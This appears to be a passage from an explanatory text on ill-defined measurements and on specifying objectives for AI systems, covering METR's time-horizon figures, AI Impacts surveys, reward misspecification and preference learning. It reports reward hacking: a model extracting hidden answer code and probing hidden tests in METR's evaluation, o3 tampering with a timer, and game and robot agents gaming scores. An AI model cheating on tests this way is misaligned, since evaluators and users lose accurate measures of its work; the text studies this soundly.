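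Whether such a common part exists depends on the body. BMI doesn't distinguish fat from muscle or show where the fat is. If exercise removes mostly abdominal fat and dieting removes muscle too, two people who reach a BMI of 24 by these methods have different bodies, and the loss of weight "by itself" might prevent 35 deaths in one case and 15 in the other. Pearl's definition still gives a number in a model that treats obesity as a single variable, but that model would omit something that affects survival. Hernán and Taubman's objection therefore remains, as a question about whether the model is good enough.

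Their objection matters most when someone has to act on the answer. An official choosing between exercise classes and a soda tax needs to know the effect of each, and the estimate of 112,000 deaths doesn't help with that choice. The estimate can still show that obese people die sooner than others, and roughly how much that adds up to, which is a reason to look for a programme that works.

### Twenty-nine teams and one dataset

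People can answer the same question differently even when they have the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams of researchers whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Every team received the same records of about 2,000 players from the top men's leagues in England, France, Germany and Spain, including how many red cards each referee had given each player. Two people had rated the players' skin tone from photographs.

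The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means dark-skinned players have twice the odds of getting a red card. Their results ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference and nine did not. The teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of other factors, such as a player's position or league. Many readers concluded that results in social science depend heavily on who does the analysis.

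Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl disagreed in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* (2021), arguing that the question was unclear and so the teams had interpreted it in different ways. It could mean whether dark-skinned players get more red cards, or whether referees treat a player differently because of his skin color.

An invented league shows why these questions need different calculations. Defenders get 6 red cards per 1,000 matches and forwards get 3, whatever their skin colour. Two-thirds of dark-skinned players are defenders and one-third are forwards, and the proportions are reversed for light-skinned players. Dark-skinned players therefore get 5 red cards per 1,000 matches and light-skinned players get 4. A team that wants to describe this difference should report a ratio of 5 to 4, or 1.25. A team that wants to know whether referees are biased should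 compare defenders with defenders and forwards with forwards, and will find a ratio of 1. Each ratio is correct for its question, so perfect data would not remove the difference between them.

Auspurg and Brüderl reanalysed the original data with a clearly defined question and used causal reasoning to decide which factors to adjust for. Their results varied only within a narrow range. This is good evidence that much of the original spread came from the vagueness of the original question, but they wrote the sharper question and chose the analyses themselves after seeing the first results. Sending their question to 29 new teams would be a stronger test. Some disagreement would probably remain, because analysts who agree on the question can still differ over how to handle rare events or doubtful photographs.

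The original teams commented on one another's methods before finishing their work, yet their results still differed widely. They might have done better if each team had first written one sentence about the number it was trying to find.

### METR's three values for one model

The same check applies to measurements of AI systems. METR, a nonprofit research group, measures the length of tasks a model can complete by its "50 per cent time horizon". A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person two hours, even if the model finishes them in five minutes. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, the horizon doesn't measure how long the model can keep running.

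To find the horizon, METR gives a model software tasks of many lengths, records which ones it completes, and fits a curve showing how its success rate declines as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also hid code in intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests that would mark its work.

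METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR usually counts these attempts as failures. If it discards them instead, the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, because some of the most informative long tasks have no attempts left. METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement.

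How cheating is counted matters so much because the horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks. In a simplified version of the curve, the odds of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours are (*h*/*t*)^*k*, where *h* is the horizon and *k* determines how quickly success declines. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are 1, a 50 per cent chance. Let *k* be 0.5 (an invented value), so that *h* is *t* times the square of the odds. If a model completes 60 per cent of eight-hour tasks, the odds are 1.5 and the horizon is 8 × 2.25 = 18 hours. If reclassifying one attempt in five raises the success rate to 80 per cent, the odds are 4 and the horizon is 8 × 16 = 128 hours, about seven times as long.

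Each treatment measures a different quantity. Counting cheating as failure measures how long a task the model completes within the rules, which a company needs to know before giving the model work. But it probably understates the model's ability, because the model might have succeeded honestly in some of the attempts where it cheated. Counting cheating as success measures how long a task the model can get the marking system to accept. That might interest a test designer, but it is of little use to an employer, because most real work has no hidden file containing the answer. Discarding the attempts is similar to leaving patients who stop taking the drug out of a drug trial's results. If a model cheats mainly when it can't solve a task, the remaining attempts make it look more capable than it is.

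None of these treatments shows how the model would perform if cheating were impossible. METR could get closer to that by fixing the tasks and rerunning them, though it also suspects that a test's instructions affect how often a model cheats. In the meantime, METR used OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This conclusion is vague, but it answers the question behind the evaluation better than any of the three numbers.

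### Two dates for nearly the same event

A forecast needs a defined quantity too. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about when machines will match human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. Some gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

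In the combined forecasts, high-level machine intelligence had a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2047, but full automation didn't reach 50 per cent until 2116, sixty-nine years later. This gap is hard to explain, because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better than people, it seems they can do every occupation better too, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

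Grace and colleagues did not know why the gap existed. They thought that if the two terms refer to the same event, the gap would seem to be an effect of wording, but they noted that the relation between tasks and occupations is debatable. The questions also differed in other ways. Only people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first had to think about several particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made them slower to believe that every job would be automated.

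The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that respondents may have expected people to keep at least one job for humans, which would explain a late date. But the question was about machines that "could be built", so a law that reserved judging for human judges would not change the correct answer. Respondents may have taken such laws into account anyway, and thezvi would have liked the survey to include clarifying questions.

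This differs from METR's problem, where even perfect data about GPT-5.6 Sol would give three time horizons because there are three definitions. If AI Impacts' two milestones are nearly the same event, someone who knew the future would give almost the same date for both. At least one set of forecasts would then be wrong by decades, and a small change in wording would have changed the answer greatly, as a small change in one figure did in the nearly parallel equations.

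Combining the two sets of answers doesn't solve the problem. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools them and gets a 20 per cent chance by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. Like the average of the three answers for Bertrand's chord, the 2073 date depends on how much weight each version of the question gets. If more people had received the question about tasks, the pooled date would probably have been earlier.

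The gap persists in the newest survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the 1,580 researchers whose answers AI Impacts analysed put the 50 per cent date at 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation. The gap is now fifty-six years, and AI Impacts still has no clear explanation for it. The answers were more than eighteen months old when they were published, and the survey probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less where AI Impacts looks for participants.

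Comparing answers to the same question over time is safer than relying on either date. The date for every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one. The date for every occupation also moved earlier, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in the latest survey. The samples differed between surveys, but both series indicate that researchers came to expect these milestones sooner.

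The survey's most quoted figure comes from asking researchers how likely it is that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their average answer was 18.3 per cent, and the median was 10 per cent. Portfolio warns that these are not estimates of the chance of extinction alone, because the question also covers futures in which people survive but no longer control what happens to them. The average does not show how the researchers would have divided the 18.3 per cent between the two outcomes.

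## Specifying an objective for a learning system

A badly defined figure misleads the people who read it. If engineers train a learning system to increase that figure, any difference between the figure and what they wanted also affects the system's behaviour.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and a reward function scores them. Training adjusts the program's *policy*, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, to raise the total score it can expect. The reward function therefore works like the question "Which policy collects the most reward?", and the trained policy is the answer. Because training uses only the reward function the engineers wrote, the policy can score very well and still not do what they intended.

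The objective may be wrong, so the highest-scoring policy is one the engineers don't want. It may be underspecified, so policies with the same score behave differently in use. Or there may be no right objective, because the available evidence doesn't determine what people want or because their wishes conflict.

### Wiener's warning

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the American mathematician Norbert Wiener reported that the most impressive learning machines of the time, which played checkers, could beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of practice. He saw a danger in giving such machines the wrong objective. He thought that governments might use similar machines to fight wars and would have to train them on war games. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what a country really wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" and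 sacrifice the country's survival. He also described a bottle factory that runs at maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that nobody is buying the bottles.

Wiener compared such machines to the magic in old stories that grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after his son dies in a factory accident. Wiener concluded that if people can't intervene once a machine has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

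The factory owner's objective was faulty from the first day, but it did no harm while the bottles sold, and he would have caught the problem in time by checking the warehouse every week. Wiener was mainly worried about machines that work too fast for anyone to notice the fault in time.

### Scoring well without doing the job

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats round a course and earn points by hitting targets along the way. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to maximise the points, expecting this to produce a good racer. The program never finished the course and got its high score by crashing round in circles, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) recall in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Researchers call this *specification gaming*, which means satisfying the written objective in a way that defeats its purpose.

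A column in Quanta Magazine, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, describes a programmer who wanted his Roomba robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. He rewarded it for speed and penalised it whenever its front bumper hit something, so it learned to drive backwards.

A programmer can easily miss this. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for each second at full speed and half a point for each second at half speed, and loses 5 points for each bump it registers. In 100 seconds, a full-speed robot that registers twelve bumps earns 100 − 60 = 40 points, while a half-speed robot that hits nothing earns 50. A programmer who thinks only of driving forwards will conclude that the rule rewards care. But a robot that reverses at full speed earns 100 points however much it hits, because its collisions don't register.

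It therefore makes sense to look, before training begins, for a way to earn the most points without doing the job. Like looking for a trivial proof of a formal statement, this finds only the tricks that somebody thinks of.

Language models also game their objectives. In 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model, when it had to make a program run faster, sometimes tampered with the timer instead. GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated in METR's 2026 evaluation, as discussed earlier. Unlike the boat-racing program, which had no way of knowing that people want boats to finish races, these models know a great deal about what people want. When METR asked o3 about its tricks afterwards, it generally acknowledged that users would not have wanted them. Test environments probably offer more chances to cheat than ordinary work does, so METR's rates may not apply elsewhere, but knowing what users want doesn't guarantee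 that a model will do it.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Suppose every apple in a collection of photographs is red and every pear is green. A classifier can separate them by shape or by colour, and either rule classifies every training picture correctly, along with every test picture from the same collection. The two rules give different answers only for fruit that breaks this pattern, such as a green apple. The objective "classify these pictures correctly" gives no reason to prefer one rule to the other, even though it isn't wrong.

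In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on fresh data from the same source. They compare it to a set of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. The 26 fortnightly incomes that had to add up to one total are an example of this. Which model the process returns then depends on details that engineers choose for convenience, such as the random seed, a number that determines things like the model's starting values.

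D'Amour and his colleagues trained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, varying only details of this kind. The models did about equally well on ordinary tests but performed differently on *stress tests*, which check for a particular behaviour that users need. A stress test may compare results for different groups of people, use data from a new source, or change one detail of an input to see whether the output changes as it should.

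R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues found an extreme case a year earlier. They trained 100 copies of a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. But their scores ranged from 0 to 66 per cent on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second.

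Some failures in use have causes other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues contrast it with the case of a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Ink did predict cancer in the training data, so any model with the best possible score would have used it. Retraining with several seeds can help distinguish the two problems. If only some copies fail, the objective didn't determine which solution the model learned. If all of them fail in the same way, the data or the objective is probably wrong, although they might all rely on colour just because it is easier to learn than shape.

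In 2021 John Miller and colleagues compared many image classifiers and found that, with some exceptions, those that scored higher on the usual test also did better on new collections of pictures. This makes the problem look less severe in one respect. The finding is still compatible with the earlier result, because a test can distinguish good models from poor ones without distinguishing among the good ones.

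In 2022 Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn proposed training several classifiers that fit the same data but disagree as much as possible on unlabelled examples from the new setting. They then use a few labels to choose which classifier to keep. One labelled green apple would be enough to choose between a classifier that uses shape and one that uses colour, but someone has to find that example.

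### What behaviour reveals about preferences

Engineers who can't write a good reward function can try to infer one from what people do, a method called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour doesn't determine a unique reward function without assumptions about how rational people are.

We can model a person as a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions and includes every bias and weakness. The resulting policy is *p*(*R*). An observer who sees only the policy can't tell which planner and reward function produced it, just as someone who knows only that two numbers multiply to 12 can't tell whether they are 3 and 4, 2 and 6, or −3 and −4.

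Suppose that Ann takes cake instead of fruit every evening.

| Explanation | Value of cake to Ann | Value of fruit to Ann | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes cake | 1 | 0 | Takes whatever she values most |
| She dislikes cake | −1 | 0 | Takes whatever she values least |
| She doesn't care | 0 | 0 | Takes cake out of habit |
| She is weak-willed | 0 | 1 | Intends to take fruit but gives in |

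All four explanations fit, but a helper who wanted to please Ann would buy cake if the first is right and fruit if the second or fourth is. We can't tell by watching her in other situations whether she perfectly maximises *R* or perfectly minimises −*R*, because the option with the highest *R* always has the lowest −*R*.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds little more than two minus signs, so an explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. Some absurd explanations are also among the simplest, such as one that gives 1 point to whatever Ann does and 0 to everything else, and treats her as perfectly rational. The weak-willed explanation needs a longer program, because it has to describe when Ann gives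 in to temptation and how strong the temptation is. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their argument that realistic explanations are complex is mostly informal, and that the measure depends on the programming language.

They recommend adding *normative assumptions*, which are about what counts as reasonable behaviour and can't come from observation alone. Many methods already assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning they choose better options more often but make random mistakes. This assumption rules out the perfect minimiser, but it also treats a regular weakness as a preference, so it would imply that Ann loves cake.

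Other researchers model specific biases, such as giving too much weight to the present, and estimate them together with the person's preferences. It may also be possible to learn how people plan from tasks where their goals are known, such as games with prizes, if their planning falls short in the same way in other tasks.

Asking Ann would provide different evidence, but her answer is also behaviour, and to use it we have to assume that she is sincere and knows what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that something as trivial as the order of the questions can change how people describe their own values.

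In practice, the perfect minimiser is the easiest case to exclude, because doing so requires only the weak assumption that people get what they want more often than not. It is harder to tell whether someone eats cake because they are fond of it or because they are weak-willed. People often disagree about this when they judge each other, and even when they judge themselves.

### A preference cycle

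A group may have no determinate preference even if everyone in it has a clear one. Suppose that three equally large groups rank the options A, B and C as follows:

- Group 1: A, then B, then C
- Group 2: B, then C, then A
- Group 3: C, then A, then B

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each option therefore beats one of the others and loses to the other, both by two to one. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

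Developers often turn choices between pairs into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option one number. If A has score *a* and B has score *b*, the model predicts that people will choose A over B with probability

e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*).

The best-fitting scores make each option's predicted average share of wins equal to its actual share. A wins 2/3 of its comparisons with B and 1/3 of those with C, an average of 1/2. B and C also average 1/2, so all three options get the same score. The model then predicts an even split for every pair, although every actual split is two to one. The scores would be the same if people were indifferent and tossed a coin, but nobody here is indifferent.

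More votes in the same proportions wouldn't change the scores, but a small change in the proportions can change which option the system chooses. If the groups have 34, 33 and 33 members, A's average share of wins is 50.5 per cent, B's is 50 and C's is 49.5. A system that maximises the score will then always choose A, even though 66 of the 100 people prefer C to it. If one person moves from group 1 to group 2, the system will always choose B.

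Adding an option can have the same effect. Suppose the groups are equal again and we add D, a slightly worse copy of B that everyone ranks just below B. If we score each option by the number of others it beats, added up across the three rankings, B gets 6, A gets 5, C gets 4 and D gets 3. B now has the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C.

Choosing each of the original options a third of the time would treat the groups equally, and it may be the best policy. But somebody has to add that principle of fairness, because the rankings alone don't determine which option the whole group wants.

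### Hidden context in human feedback

Companies that build chatbots use this kind of scoring. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, developers fit a reward model to their choices, and training pushes the chatbot towards replies with high scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who made the choice.

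They prove that, when people compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank the options by their average share of wins, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. This often gives a sensible result, for example when disagreements are random and affect every option in the same way. But it discards the strength of people's preferences.

Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions, including on the Pell Grant, US government aid for poorer students. Suppose that 80 of 100 users are well off, find this information slightly annoying and lose 1 point each, while the other 20 gain 20 points each. If points are comparable between people, including the information gives a net gain of 400 − 80 = 320 points. But 80 of the 100 choose the reply without it, so training pushes the chatbot to leave it out.

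If the poorer students gained only 2 points each, including the information would produce a net loss of 40 points, but all 100 people would choose as before. The comparisons therefore can't show which reply does more good overall. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

People may also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the cycle with groups of 34, 33 and 33, the members of group 2 get A, their last choice. If they all pretended to prefer C to B, C, their second choice, would win.

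Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed giving each reply a range of scores instead of a single one, so that disagreement remains visible. They tested this on Anthropic's collection of comparisons, in which people had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply, and counted how often each reward model ranked the harmful reply above a safe one.

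| Training comparisons | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single scores | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, low end of each range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the low end of the range penalises replies that do well by one standard and badly by the other. The improvement depends on using the low end. Without it, the same model preferred the harmful reply in 32.1 per cent of cases, more often than the model with single scores did. The experiment tested only the reward models and did not train chatbots with them.

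### Treating the written reward as evidence

Engineers who know they can't write a perfect reward function can build a program that doesn't take the written one literally. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design*, in which the program treats the written function as evidence of what its designers wanted. It assumes the function leads to good behaviour in the situations the designers had in mind, and considers which other intentions could have led them to write it.

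Suppose Wiener's factory owner wrote "one point per bottle" when every bottle sold at a profit. The factory would have behaved the same way if he had written "maximise profit", so his wording is no evidence for one intention over the other. When orders collapse, the two intentions require opposite actions. Hadfield-Menell's program plans for the worst case among the plausible intentions, so it would stop production, because unsold bottles lose money.

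The method only covers intentions that somebody has listed as possibilities. If "profit" isn't on the list, the program will fill the warehouse with no uncertainty about whether it should. The method also requires information about which situations the designers had in mind. When most situations are new, planning for the worst may prevent the program from doing anything useful.

### Asking before acting

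A program that is unsure what people want may do better by asking them. A simple calculation, based on earlier work by Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues, shows why. Suppose an action has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 points to the user and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average. If the program asks first and the user always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is worth 10 points, and the average rises to 0.8 × 10 = 8 points.

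The advantage shrinks if users make mistakes. If they give the wrong decision in a fraction *e* of cases, whether the action is good or bad, asking is worth 8(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 8 − 12*e* points. That is more than 4 only if *e* is less than one-third. Interruptions also have a cost, which is why systems can't ask about everything. (Training a language model to ask for a missing fact, as Tong and colleagues did, applies the same idea to individual questions.)

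The most serious difficulty is that the program asks only while it is uncertain. If its model of people's preferences is wrong, it can become confident in a wrong conclusion and stop asking. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which such a model leads to disastrous decisions with high confidence. Requiring the program to ask before certain actions would avoid this, but someone would have to list those actions.

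### Written principles

Developers can also state what they want in ordinary language. In a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a language model revises its own replies according to a list of principles, then uses the principles to judge pairs of replies. These judgements replace some of the human comparisons. People can read the principles and argue about them, which they can't usefully do with a million separate comparisons.

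But principles leave a lot to interpretation. Quanta Magazine's column gives the example of truthfulness. We want an AI system to be truthful, but we may also want it to hold back some of the truth to protect someone's privacy or safety, or to avoid insulting them. A list that includes both truthfulness and privacy doesn't determine what to do when they conflict. The model's earlier training then determines how much weight each one gets, so two models could follow the same list quite differently. A principle also can't settle a question that has no answer. "Choose the reply that most people prefer" is clear, but it doesn't select a reply in the cycle of A, B and C.

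### Whether language models have eased the problem

Language models usually interpret ordinary requests sensibly, unlike the genies and enchanted brooms of old stories. In 2023 this started an argument about whether researchers had exaggerated how hard it is to specify an objective. The argument concerned the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organisation that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI.

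In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI discussed Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares considered the story fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, cites the talk as evidence that MIRI's researchers had expected two separate problems. One was to write an explicit function that evaluates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and the other was to make an AI system pursue the outcomes that function rates highly. Barnett argues that GPT-4 showed the first problem to be easier than they had thought. He reasons that because GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what he meant, engineers would soon be able to use such a model's judgements as the function.

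He argued that anyone could get GPT-4's judgements just by asking. An AI system that merely understood people's values might withhold that knowledge or lie about it. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI systems to be unable to understand them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied that he had always expected an advanced system to predict human judgements well. He thinks the difficulty is getting human values into the system's own preferences, and that their complexity matters because it makes this harder. Another critic observed that a very short program could also phone a random person and ask what is good, but nobody would think this solved much of the problem.

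Soares replied that sensible answers to ethical dilemmas are not enough, because the function must still pick out good outcomes when a powerful system searches for whatever scores highest. In an invented example, a judge is right about 99 per cent of both good and bad plans, and a system generates a million plans, of which 1,000 are good. The judge approves 990 good plans and 9,990 bad ones, so about 91 per cent of the approved plans are bad. A judge that is reliable enough for everyday questions can therefore be a poor target for a large search.

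A 2022 experiment by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton supports Soares on this point. They used one reward model in place of human judgement and trained others to imitate it. When they optimised replies for an imitation's score, the original's score rose at first and then fell, while the imitation's score kept rising. This happened less with larger imitations, so better reward models should help, but they don't remove the problem.

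Part of the disagreement came from using "human values" to mean two different things. Barnett meant roughly what people report when asked, while MIRI's researchers meant something closer to what people would want after long, well-informed reflection. Researchers can compare GPT-4's answers with what people report, but not with the results of that reflection, which nobody has.

In a restatement a year later, Barnett emphasised behaviour. He wrote that many people around 2015 had expected a general AI system to follow a slightly flawed goal rigidly to a disastrous extreme, and that language models typically don't do this. That is a fair description of how they handle most requests, but it fits o3's tampering less well, since o3 knew what the user wanted and still optimised for the measured time. Such behaviour doesn't refute Barnett's claim about specifying values, but it supports the view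 that understanding a value differs from pursuing it.

The debate has since moved from what MIRI once believed to whether understanding a goal makes a system more likely to pursue it. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that a system can know what "honesty" means without being motivated by it, but argues that current systems learn such concepts very early, which makes the concepts more likely to shape their motivations. By contrast, natural selection, a common comparison in arguments for pessimism, could not aim people's motives directly at spreading their genes, because our ancestors had no concept of genes.

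In 2025, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that language models behave sensibly mainly because they first learn to imitate human writing, and that literal-minded behaviour could return in systems that learn mostly from rewards. If he is right, the understanding that models gain from imitation will help much less once they are trained mainly on rewards.
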